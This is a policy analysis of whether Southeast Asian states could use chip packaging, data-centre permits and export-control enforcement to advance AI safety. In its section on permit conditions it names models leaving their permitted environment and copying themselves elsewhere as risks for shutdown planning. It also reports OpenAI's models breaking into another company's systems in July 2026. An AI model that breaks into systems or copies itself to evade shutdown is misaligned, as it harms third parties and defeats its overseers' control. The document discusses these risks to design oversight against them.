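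| Design | American companies, with about half of world revenue | Small, though Malaysia and Vietnam are investing in it |
| Wafer fabrication | Taiwan and South Korea, with all capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022 | Singapore makes memory and older kinds of chip; Malaysia makes power chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Micron, an American company, is building a packaging plant in Singapore |
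| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Intel has a new complex in Penang, Malaysia; an Austrian company makes substrates nearby |
| Conventional packaging and testing | China and Taiwan | Malaysia, the Philippines, Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand all do this work |
| Server assembly | Mostly Taiwanese contract manufacturers | Thailand makes circuit boards, and several countries assemble electronics |

The difference between conventional and advanced packaging matters most for AI. In conventional packaging, a machine connects one chip to its base with fine wires or small bumps of solder. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Penang's work as mostly conventional. An accelerator has to exchange data with its memory much faster than these connections usually allow, so advanced packaging places the two very close together and links them through a piece of densely wired silicon.

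The Taiwanese company TSMC leads in advanced packaging, but it was still short of capacity in August 2026. *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google's TPU will use EMIB, a rival packaging method from Intel. Intel's Penang complex will support EMIB, according to TrendForce (2026), and Malaysia's prime minister expected the complex to open later that year (CRN Asia, *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year*, 2026). But Intel has also invested in advanced packaging in New Mexico and has reportedly set up EMIB at a partner's plant in South Korea, so Google's chips don't have to go through Malaysia.

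Substrates may become more important sooner. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AT&S to invest up to EUR2 billion in Malaysia* that the Austrian company AT&S is expanding its operations in Kulim to meet AI demand, with long-term customer commitments covering the cost. A substrate shortage after the pandemic showed that a relatively simple part can delay expensive chips.

### What the 13 per cent figure measures

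Malaysia's economy minister said in July 2026 that the country contributes around 13 per cent of global assembly, testing and packaging "activities", according to Xinhua's *E&E sector continues to drive Malaysia's exports, official says* (2026). Other sources use the same figure for different things. AMRO, which monitors the region's economies, gives it as a share of the market, and Business Today's *Deputy Minister* (2023) gives it as a share of output. Wong and colleagues apply it only to outsourced work, which would exclude plants where a company such as Intel packages its own chips.

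Varadarajan and colleagues measure capacity at both in-house and outsourced plants and put Malaysia's share at about 7 per cent in 2022. Both this and the 13 per cent figure could be right if they measure different things. But the 13 per cent figure was already in use in 2023, so it isn't a fresh measurement of an industry that has grown quickly since then.

Neither number measures how many AI accelerators pass through Malaysia. A plant that packages a million car sensors may matter less to a frontier developer than one that packages ten thousand accelerators. Since Penang's work is mostly conventional and the leading method is Taiwanese, Malaysia's share of accelerator packaging is probably well below its share of all chip packaging, though no public data separates the two.

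The export figures also cover more than chips. Wong and colleagues report that electrical and electronic goods account for 44.3 per cent of Malaysia's exports, while the minister put the share at 48.2 per cent for the first five months of 2026. About 65 per cent of those goods are semiconductors, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes nearly RM800 billion in electronics exports in 2026* (2026), which implies that chips make up a little under a third of all exports. These figures show how much Malaysia depends on the industry, but they don't measure the reverse.

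### If Malaysia delayed shipments

Suppose Malaysia announced that its customs service would hold chip exports for three months unless American developers let Malaysian scientists test new models before release.

Some customers would quickly notice a disruption. *Supply chains and geopolitical crisis* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States imports more semiconductor products from Malaysia than from anywhere else. A Malaysian deputy minister recalled the American commerce secretary saying that Detroit's car factories had to stop when Covid closed plants in Malaysia. A server also contains many ordinary chips, including some that regulate its power supply. Malaysia and Singapore together account for about a third of world exports in the category that includes these chips. A developer could therefore have all the accelerators it needs and still be delayed by the lack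 of a cheap Malaysian part.

How much a stoppage would matter depends on whether anyone else makes the part. A developer with 500,000 accelerators that expects 40,000 more each month would have 620,000 after three months. If a tenth of the new servers need Malaysian parts, a three-month stoppage would leave it with 608,000, or 2 per cent fewer. If every new server needs a Malaysian part with no substitute, it would still have only 500,000, or 19 per cent fewer. In either case, it could keep training on the chips it already has.

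Most conventional packaging can be done elsewhere. China and Taiwan had nearly 60 per cent of world assembly, packaging and testing capacity in 2022, and Varadarajan and colleagues expect Vietnam's share to rise from less than 1 per cent to 9 per cent by 2032. They describe a step as vulnerable when one region has more than 65 per cent of the market, and Malaysia is far below that. Switching plants would still take time because customers have to check that the new plant's work is reliable. Building a new advanced plant takes much longer. Intel announced its Penang investment in 2021 and was still preparing to open the complex in 2026.

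Malaysia's plants also work on wafers that mostly come from abroad. Taiwan is the largest source of the country's chip imports. Once the government made its threat, chipmakers would start sending new wafers elsewhere, and customs could hold only what was already in the country.

Foreign companies own many of the important plants, including Intel, Germany's Infineon and Taiwan's ASE. Intel alone employed 15,000 people in Malaysia in 2023 (Cheng, 2023, *Top U.S. chipmaker expanding heavily in Malaysia to meet growing global demand*). A dispute about models these companies mostly do not train would cost them sales and give them good reason to build their next factories elsewhere. Washington was already pressing American chipmakers to expand at home (Evertiq, 2025). The chip industry and closely related businesses contribute almost 6 per cent of Malaysia's GDP, so even a gradual departure would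 be painful.

The United States could retaliate with tariffs. In August 2025 it began charging a general tariff of 19 per cent on Malaysian goods, but as of October it exempted about four-fifths of the country's chip exports to the United States. Based on 2024 trade, the exempt chips were worth about $10 billion a year. A 19 per cent tariff on them would cost importers $1.9 billion a year if trade stayed the same, though some importers would switch suppliers instead. President Trump had also floated a 100 per cent tariff on imported chips, with exemptions for companies that manufacture in the United States.

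Only the last part of the test favours Malaysia, because early testing is a demand about safety and not just access. But as with Tanjung, the threat would reach the developer only through the chipmaker. The developer could also promise early testing, wait for the chips to arrive and then offer very little. A general stoppage would also hit factories in neighbouring countries whose support Malaysia would want, because ASEAN is the largest buyer of Malaysia's chips.

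The Philippines would have similar problems. Electronics made up 70 per cent of its exports in September 2026, according to *Go pushes bigger Philippine role in global AI, chip race* (Magsaysay, 2026). The OECD lists foreign-owned plants there such as Allegro MicroSystems, which has 3,000 employees.

### Stronger chokepoints in the Netherlands and Taiwan

The trade body SEMI (2026) says much of the chip industry's strategic leverage lies in wafer fabrication, where Southeast Asia is weaker. Fabrication depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuits on the wafer. The Dutch company ASML has 87 per cent of the lithography market. A customer cut off from ASML cannot simply order from another country, as it often could with packaging. Yet, as mentioned earlier, even ASML's position gave the Dutch government little leverage over Washington.

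Taiwan has even more direct leverage over frontier AI. It had 69 per cent of the world's fabrication capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, and Singh and colleagues put its share of the most advanced chips above 90 per cent. A new fabrication plant can take five years or more to bring into operation. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, American developers would soon run short of new accelerators. But Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and support against China, so it could hardly risk making the threat.

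Taiwan's advantage should also shrink. Varadarajan and colleagues expect its share of this capacity to fall to 47 per cent by 2032, as companies build more plants in the United States, Europe and Japan. Malaysia is easier to replace than either Taiwan or the Netherlands and is also exposed to American retaliation. Pooling its position with other countries would make it harder to replace but, as with the earlier proposals, would add the risk of defection.

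### Minerals from Indonesia and the Philippines

Indonesia has already used a mineral as leverage. It mines more than half of the world's nickel, and in 2020 it banned exports of unprocessed ore so that companies would refine the metal locally. Companies, many of them Chinese, built smelters there. They needed the ore and could not quickly find as much elsewhere, and the new factories and jobs helped to cover the cost of the ban.

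This worked because the buyers of the ore could do what Indonesia wanted, but nickel smelting companies cannot make OpenAI test a model more carefully. Most nickel also goes into stainless steel and batteries, so cutting off the supply would harm many other industries before it seriously affected AI.

The chip industry uses tin more directly, as the main metal in the solder that joins chips to circuit boards. Indonesia is one of the largest exporters. But an accelerator contains so little tin that its manufacturer could pay several times the usual price or keep a large stock. It could also buy tin from other countries.

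The Philippines also mines a lot of nickel, but most of its ore goes to China, and an export ban would hurt smelters there long before it affected an American developer. Philippine legislators dropped a proposed ban on ore exports in 2025. The chipmaking minerals with the most concentrated supply, such as gallium and rare earths, come mainly from China.

### Has a government tied chips to safety?

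Governments have often used chip supplies to put pressure on each other. In 2019, during a wider political dispute, Japan tightened controls on three materials that South Korea needed for chipmaking, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers. Dongwoo Fine Chem later announced a new photoresist line in South Korea, partly to reduce reliance on Japanese imports. Japan's pressure encouraged substitution even though Japan was much harder to replace as a supplier than a conventional packaging plant would be.

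The closest precedent for a safety condition is a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to cap exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. APLN's *AI Competition in Southeast Asia* notes that the cap would have applied to most ASEAN members. Data centre operators could have qualified for larger orders by meeting security standards, some of which would have helped protect model weights from theft. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

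That rule concerned how buyers secured their data centres, and did not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. No Southeast Asian government is known to have made chip exports depend on such tests. ASEAN finalised a semiconductor roadmap for 2026 to 2030 in November 2026. Magsaysay describes its priorities as talent, technology and infrastructure, and investment in supply chains. In the speech presenting the roadmap, the Philippine finance secretary called for responsible AI but did not propose withholding chips to get it.

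### Building checks into the chips

The region's plants could contribute to AI safety without threatening to stop work, for example by helping to make chips that can prove roughly where they are. The designer gives each chip a secret digital key and a circuit that uses it to sign messages. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

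Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A server in Singapore could therefore rule out Beijing, but it could not reliably tell whether the chip was in Johor or Batam.

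A testing plant is a sensible place to write the key into the chip and record its serial number. A packaging plant could add a layer that erases the key or breaks if someone opens the package. Governments could pay for secure rooms, inspect how plants handle keys and certify the ones that do it well. Key security matters because an employee who copied a key might be able to make a smuggled chip appear to be somewhere else.

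But the plant can't add these features by itself. The designer has to include the circuits, and buyers have to accept being checked. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking functions and back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegations. A Malaysian plant known for adding location checks might lose Chinese customers and some of the neutrality that attracts investment.

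The features also would not stop an approved developer from releasing a dangerous model. They would mainly be used to enforce limits on who can have the chips, or to help verify an international agreement on training. Malaysia could usefully offer to help with this if Intel's Penang complex handled large numbers of accelerators. Until then, Taiwan's plants are better placed to help.

### Evidence that would settle the question

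Chipmakers already have data that could answer much of this question. A list of the parts in an AI server, with the plants approved to make each one, would show whether any part made in Southeast Asia has no substitute. Records from the Covid closures would show how long customers took to move their orders and whether they moved them back.

Intel's contracts for its Penang complex would be especially informative. If the complex packaged most of Google's accelerators and no other plant could take over within a year, Malaysia's position would be much stronger than its 7 or 13 per cent share suggests. The government would still need a way to use its leverage over a chipmaker to get a safety commitment from an AI developer. The best evidence that this can be done would be a supply contract in which a developer accepted outside safety tests to get its chips on time.

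## What can a state that hosts AI data centres require?

Companies can install AI chips in almost any country, but once the chips are running in a data centre, they depend on one government for land, electricity and water. Malaysia and Indonesia already have sites that could train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Governments in the region use permits to make operators save water and power. They could also attach safety conditions to these permits, but none appears to have done so.

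### Who runs what, and where

Singapore has 1,118 megawatts (MW) of live IT capacity, the power available to the computers themselves, and Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, has 1,110 MW, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Johor has another 8,542 MW in its pipeline. Invest Johor, a state agency, quotes an official who put the state's capacity at nearly 2,000 MW in 2025, which may include sites not yet running. Plans are an even less reliable guide to how much capacity is in use. At the end of 2024, 38 Malaysian projects had agreements for up to 5,900 MW of electricity but were using only 405 MW.

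The operators in Johor include DayOne of Singapore, NTT of Japan, ZDATA of China and Bridge Data Centres, which the American firm Bain Capital backs. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have invested there.

Indonesia has about 580 MW of data centre capacity and wants 1,300 MW (Lempp, 2026, *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity*). On Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, companies are planning or building at least 16 new data centres despite limited water and electricity (Fadli, 2026, *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies*). In West Java, BDx has broken ground on a large campus whose first phase should open in early 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore-based firm BDx breaks ground on 640 MW AI data center*). Thailand is further behind,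 but Google committed $1 billion to a data centre there in 2024, and developers are building larger campuses in the south.

These totals mix AI with ordinary cloud computing. The research group Epoch AI tracks specialised AI sites through satellite images and company documents, but does not separate training from inference. The largest site it tracks in the region is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus has 473 MW of IT power and as much computing power as 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The owner of the chips is unknown.

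The largest site in the United States, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a power capacity of 1,246 MW and computing power equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s. Nusajaya has about 40 per cent as much computing power, so it would be a large site in any country. But it accounts for only 3 per cent of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, most of which are American. A developer in California that lost access to Johor would still have plenty of other places to train models.

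### A training run in Batam

The Australian company Firmus plans a 360 MW campus in Batam with up to 170,000 Nvidia accelerators. Wong and colleagues write that all of them will run from the first quarter of 2027. Quartz (2026) reports that the campus should open that quarter, but TelecomTV's *Firmus to build 170,000 GPU AI factory campus with NVIDIA* reports that the agreement covers chips through 2027 and 2028. Firmus will rent computing power to AI start-ups, software vendors and other businesses, so customers will probably use the campus for both training and inference.

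The computing speed of an existing site nearby suggests how fast the full campus could train a model. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* puts that site at 72 MW and 1.67 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that speeds up training. The new campus would have five times the power, so if its chips are equally efficient, its top speed would be 8.35 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 4.9 × 10^15 per accelerator.

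No training run reaches the top speed, because chips wait for data and sometimes fail. Assuming that the run achieves 35 per cent of it:

10^26 ÷ (8.35 × 10^20 × 0.35) ≈ 342,000 seconds, or about four days

The same assumptions give these times for other sites:

| Site | IT power | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,246 MW | 1.1 days |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | 824 MW | 1.6 days |
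| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 473 MW | 2.9 days |
| Firmus campus, Batam (planned) | 360 MW | 4 days |
| Oracle, Batam | 72 MW | 20 days |

The result for the Firmus campus depends on several assumptions. If the 360 MW includes cooling and other overheads, the run would take five or six days. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower but more precise, it would take about eight. A customer that rented a tenth of the chips would need 40 days. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which are part of the order, could shorten all these times.

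The threshold is also low for a campus this size. A three-month run on all 170,000 chips would use about 2.3 × 10^27 operations, more than twenty times California's figure. If Indonesia asked operators for quarterly reports on large training runs, a customer could finish one and remove the model long before the report was due.

### The powers a host already uses

A host government decides whether an operator may build, how much water and electricity it gets, and what tax relief it receives. If the government also requires an operating licence, it can set conditions that apply for as long as the site runs and give inspectors the right to enter.

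Johor has used the first of these powers most actively. In April 2024 the state set up a committee of 20 agencies that reviews each project before the operator can seek planning permission. It examines water and electricity needs, cooling and energy efficiency, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output*. W.Media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* adds that operators must use reclaimed water and build away from housing estates.

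Johor's decisions on water are better evidence of how strict it is than the often-quoted claim that it rejects about 30 per cent of applications. *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that 19 data centres asked for a total of 73 million litres of treated water a day and received 21 million. In November 2025 the state also stopped approving two categories of more basic data centre that can use up to 50 million litres a day (The Star, *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, 2025). The 30 per cent figure rests on only 14 applications from overseas operators, of which the committee had turned down four, some because the sites lacked adequate utilities (Malay Mail, 2024).

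ZDATA told Reuters that it uses only treated wastewater, NTT said it would install a closed cooling system, and Bridge said solar energy supplied more than half of its power in the state. These are the companies' own statements, but they suggest that operators will redesign a site to get it approved.

Other Malaysian authorities set conditions on local content and on what data centres are used for. The state of Selangor wants 30 per cent local content in areas such as cooling systems and chip design. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the federal government had been limiting approvals for non-AI data centres and giving priority to AI ones. Officials who apply this policy must already ask what a data centre is for, so they could also ask whether customers will train very large models there.

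Singapore has gone further by regulating sites after they open. It had already stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they were straining its land, water and electricity. On 7 October 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences. The licensing threshold is 3 MW of critical IT load, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026). A site the size of Nusajaya would be more than 150 times that threshold.

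The regulator, IMDA, will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore. It may also act against operators that fail to deliver the economic benefits they promised. Mandatory security and resilience standards will replace voluntary ones. But the purpose is to keep services running after an outage in 2023 disrupted banking and payments, as Zaidi (2026) explains in *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres*. The draft included a duty to report incidents, which Telecompaper's *Singapore proposes licensing regime for major data centres and cloud providers* describes as part of the resilience rules. A data centre could meet such standards while a customer used it to train a dangerous model.

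### What safety conditions could look like

A government that wanted to make AI development safer could add five conditions to a permit or licence.

| Condition | What the operator would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Record who rents large numbers of chips and who uses them in the end | A reseller or shell company hides the real user |
| Notice of very large training runs | Tell the government before a customer starts one | The customer splits the run between accounts or countries |
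| Protection of model weights | Encrypt the weights, limit staff access and restrict outgoing data | Thieves get the weights from the developer's own offices |
| Incident reports | Report stolen weights or a model that leaves its permitted environment | The operator does not notice |
| Shutdown procedures | Practise isolating one customer's chips within minutes | Copies of the model keep running elsewhere |

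A rule requiring notice of large training runs needs a measure that data centre operators can check. Operators cannot easily count mathematical operations, but they already count chip-hours to bill their customers. In the Batam example, 10^26 operations take about 16 million chip-hours. Indonesia could require notice two weeks before any customer starts a run that the customer expects to exceed, say, 10 million chip-hours. The lower figure would leave some room for faster chips and more efficient training, but officials would have to revise it regularly.

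Protecting weights matters even if the region never trains a frontier model. A developer that runs inference in Johor has to put a copy of the weights there, and a thief who takes that copy has the same model as one who breaks into the developer's headquarters. Limiting outgoing data is a simple defence. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could send them out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, but would need more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives guards much longer to notice. The limit would suit a training site, which has little need to send out much data until the model is finished. A busy inference site needs faster connections, so it would have to rely more on encryption and access controls.

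Shutdown procedures should let a data centre's operator cut off one customer without turning off the whole building. A data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI developer, so officials would hesitate to shut it all down. The operator should be able to disconnect the customer's chips from the network first, save the records that investigators need, and then cut power to those chips. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a quick disconnection could have limited the damage, though it would have been much less useful if the models had already copied themselves to servers in another country.

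No government in the region appears to impose these conditions as AI safety rules. Singapore's new standards overlap with some of them, because better physical and network security also helps protect model weights. American export rules may lead operators to check who owns their customers, but for a different purpose.

### What a host can observe

Officials can learn a good deal without reading anyone's data. They can count the chips, compare serial numbers with delivery records and measure each building's electricity use. The operator can tell them how many chip-hours each customer bought and how much data went in and out.

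Together, these records give some idea of what a customer is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same task for days or weeks, exchanging a lot of data with each other but little with the outside world. Inference rises and falls with user demand, and the answers are sent to users outside the data centre. If one customer in Batam used 100,000 chips continuously for a month and sent out almost no data, an inspector would have good reason to ask about it.

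But these patterns don't prove whether a data centre is training a model or running inference. Some modern training has a model attempt millions of tasks and rewards it for the successful attempts, which looks much like inference. A customer can also run inference in large batches overnight, which can look like training. None of these measurements shows what the model can do or whether its developer tested it properly. The government would need documents from the developer or access for its own testers to find that out.

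A host state could ask for such documents before a large training run begins. This condition would come closer than any other to changing how a developer builds a model. It is also one of the easiest to avoid, because a developer that has not started a run can start it in another country.

### Finding the final customer

A data centre's owner may know very little about who uses it. In Batam, DayOne built the site that Oracle reportedly leases. Oracle rents computing power to customers, some of whom may build services for other companies. If Indonesia asked only DayOne for a customer list, the list might include only Oracle.

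The duty therefore has to fall on whichever company rents out the chips, and that company has to pass it on to any reseller by contract. Singapore has a suitable starting point because its legislation covers large cloud providers as well as data centres. A government could also exempt small customers. A student in Hanoi who rents eight chips for a weekend is not going to train a frontier model, and checking thousands of such customers would distract the operator from the few that matter.

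Remote access still makes it hard to identify customers. The Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data into Malaysia had to cross a border, but a customer who uploads data from abroad may never meet anyone in the country. Although the operator can check company registers and payment records, it will struggle to find the real owner behind three shell companies in three countries. It would still know which account was using 50,000 chips, and could suspend that account until the customer answered its questions satisfactorily.

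### Would operators leave?

Operators move elsewhere when a government refuses them. Singapore's moratorium sent about $35 billion of investment to Johor, according to AsiaOne. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that stricter rules in Malaysia could send some projects to Thailand, where enquiries were already increasing. TechRepublic reports that 23.3 per cent of rentable data centre space is vacant in Bangkok and 20.5 per cent in Jakarta, compared with 0.7 per cent in Johor.

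Unlike Singapore when it refused everyone, Johor lets operators build if they meet its conditions, and they have kept coming despite two years of stricter vetting. The Savills analyst described Johor as "amongst the most stable" for infrastructure, government support and resources. Indonesia, one of the obvious alternatives, had blackouts in mid-2026. *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* (Lee, 2026) reports that operators in Singapore asked for more time to meet the draft law's energy-efficiency rules.

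The vacant space elsewhere could take only part of a large site. Even if Jakarta's vacancy rate of 20.5 per cent applied to all of Indonesia's 580 MW, about 120 MW would be free, a quarter of Nusajaya's capacity. An operator that wanted to move the whole campus would have to build a new one. Nusajaya took more than three years from the first land clearing to the opening of its latest buildings. A new site also needs power lines and substations, and Johor itself is short of these. The property firm JLL estimates that 57 per cent of data centre projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, partly because of grid connections and local opposition.

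Leaving Johor would be extremely expensive for the operator. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Nusajaya at $17.9 billion, including the chips. If the site loses its value evenly over five years, each year out of use costs about $3.6 billion. If Johor's safety conditions cost, say, $50 million a year for guards, audits and record-keeping, the operator would complain but pay. Its banks would probably insist on it, since seven of them have just lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for Johor (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

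A government has the most power over data centres that are already running, because a company that has not yet built can compare Johor's conditions with Thailand's and choose between them. But if the government surprises existing owners with expensive new rules, the next investor may go elsewhere. It can reduce this risk by announcing conditions early and applying them when operators want to renew a licence or add buildings. Johor will have many chances to do this because so many data centres are planned there.

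The operator's customers can leave more easily than the operator can. A developer that rents chips in Batam can train its next model in Texas, although a long contract may make it pay for the Batam chips anyway. Firmus expects contracts worth up to $30 billion over six years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*). A Chinese developer that cannot get the same chips at home has fewer alternatives, so Malaysia may have more influence over it than over an American one.

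The host also comes to depend on the data centres. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a forecast by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centres could account for about 40 per cent of Johor's electricity demand by 2035. If several large operators then left, the national utility would have power lines and substations that nobody was paying for. A threat to close a site would worry the utility almost as much as the operator, so Johor would be wiser to rely on fines and delaying permission to expand.

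### Competition between neighbours

Johor, Batam and Singapore compete for many of the same customers, who want to be close to Singapore's banks, companies and undersea cables. If Johor alone required notice of large training runs, an operator could build its next campus on Batam and still be within an hour's ferry ride of Singapore. A customer that wanted to hide a run could buy 4 million chip-hours from each of four sites in different countries and stay below a 10 million chip-hour limit in each. This would slow the run, because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances.

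The three governments could remove much of this advantage by setting the same requirements. They would need a common customer form, the same chip-hour threshold and an agreement to share the totals for very large customers, but not a treaty or the consent of all eleven ASEAN members. Singapore could write the first version of these requirements into the standards under its new law. Johor could add them to the committee's review, and Indonesia could require compliance before the Firmus campus receives the rest of its chips.

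## Does policing restricted chips serve AI safety?

Firmus's supplier also needs American permission to send the chips ordered for Batam. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand have needed a US licence unless the buyer is American or has an American parent company. The aim is to stop diversion, which means passing controlled chips to a buyer or use that the export licence rules forbid. Southeast Asian customs officers and regulators do part of the policing, and their records could one day help verify an international limit on training. But the American rules only restrict who may use the chips, and do not require anyone to test a model.

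### From a worldwide rule to a regional one

The AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 cap on chip exports, set security standards for data centres. It also controlled exports of the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

By July 2025 the US Commerce Department had drafted narrower controls on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected chips were being smuggled to China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. While those controls were still in draft, Malaysia began requiring a Strategic Trade Permit, from 14 July, for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Baker Botts'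 *U.S. AI Chip Policy* explains that the permit rests on the "catch-all" provision of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets officials control goods that are not on its usual list.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published guidance that a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates, including in Malaysia. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, reports that this requirement dated from 2023. Some companies may have assumed that it lapsed with the Diffusion Rule, and a supply chain source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through the gap in about a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not affect the requirement,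 because the requirement was older.

The guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover selling computing power through the cloud, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip for its subsidiary in Johor could still rent one there.

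### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with renting as well. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers ordinary AI systems too.)

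The separate licence requirement for the four ASEAN countries and Brazil applies even to buyers with no link to China. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) suggests the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. On Batam, Oracle should qualify for the exemption, but Firmus, an Australian company, should not.

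BIS also changed the rules for chip factories, which must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that factories now have fewer ways to show this when the designer lacks American approval. This applies to packaging plants as well as fabricators, so a plant in Penang that takes on advanced work will have to check more carefully who designed the chips.

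The rule defines a "significant" amount of computing power as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. The unit is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

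At 35 per cent of their top speed, as in the earlier Batam example, 760 H100s would need about six years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore applies to many customers that could not train a frontier model with the chips they rent. That makes sense if the aim is to deny computing power to Chinese companies, since smaller systems can also have military uses, but it would be a poor way to identify the training runs that most need safety tests.

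BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It threatens them with import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system.

### What the known cases establish

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about who would ultimately receive their servers. Ministers said the servers had gone to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The charges are under Singapore's criminal law and do not allege a breach of American export rules. The court adjourned the case several times that year while police investigated. A conviction for lying to suppliers would not prove that any chips reached China.

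The Thai case could be much larger. Gerald Mako writes in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* that in May 2026 American authorities publicly accused a Bangkok company of helping Alibaba and other Chinese companies obtain Nvidia servers worth billions of dollars. The company's ties to Thailand's national AI programme make the case embarrassing for the government, but Mako reports no conviction.

It is less clear whether the Chinese engineers who reportedly carried training data into Malaysia broke any rule. If they only rented chips that a data centre had imported lawfully, Wiley Rein's account suggests that American export controls did not forbid it at the time. In the November rule, BIS makes several claims about whether earlier arrangements like this were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

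Washington can also punish a company without taking it to court. *US AI chip blacklist* (Goh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington added seven companies to its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can sell them, and that Malaysia urged its data centres to cut ties with all seven. The seven apparently include Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of those chips may have gone to China, but this remains unproven.

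Malaysia's own enforcement has had some success. In October 2026 its customs service seized AI chips worth about 49.5 million ringgit ($12 million) while pursuing a suspected smuggling syndicate, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 400 chips. Even monthly seizures of this size would total fewer than 5,000 chips a year, compared with the hundreds of thousands that reportedly went to Chinese-owned buyers through the licensing gap.

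### Finding out who owns the customer

Most enforcement work consists of checking documents. Mako explains that many Chinese technology companies own their subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies, often in places that publish little about ownership, such as the British Virgin Islands. These layers change when companies merge or reorganise. Data centre operators and local regulators often lack current ownership records, so they have to do much more than a standard customer check.

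Suppose a company in Singapore rents 5,000 chips in a Johor data centre. The operator checks the company's registration and finds that a holding company abroad owns it. The operator then has to trace the ownership up to the ultimate parent. If a Shenzhen company buys the holding company six months later, the data centre needs an American licence to continue the service. Someone has to notice the sale, even though the customer's name and address stay the same.

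Mako thinks many governments in the region are willing to enforce the controls but lack the expertise and resources. Singapore is in the strongest position because it already has robust export controls. Thailand is more exposed, since data centre investment has grown quickly and the Bangkok case has put the government under pressure. Mako recommends that governments learn to verify ownership and chip use themselves, and coordinate so that the great powers cannot set them against each other.

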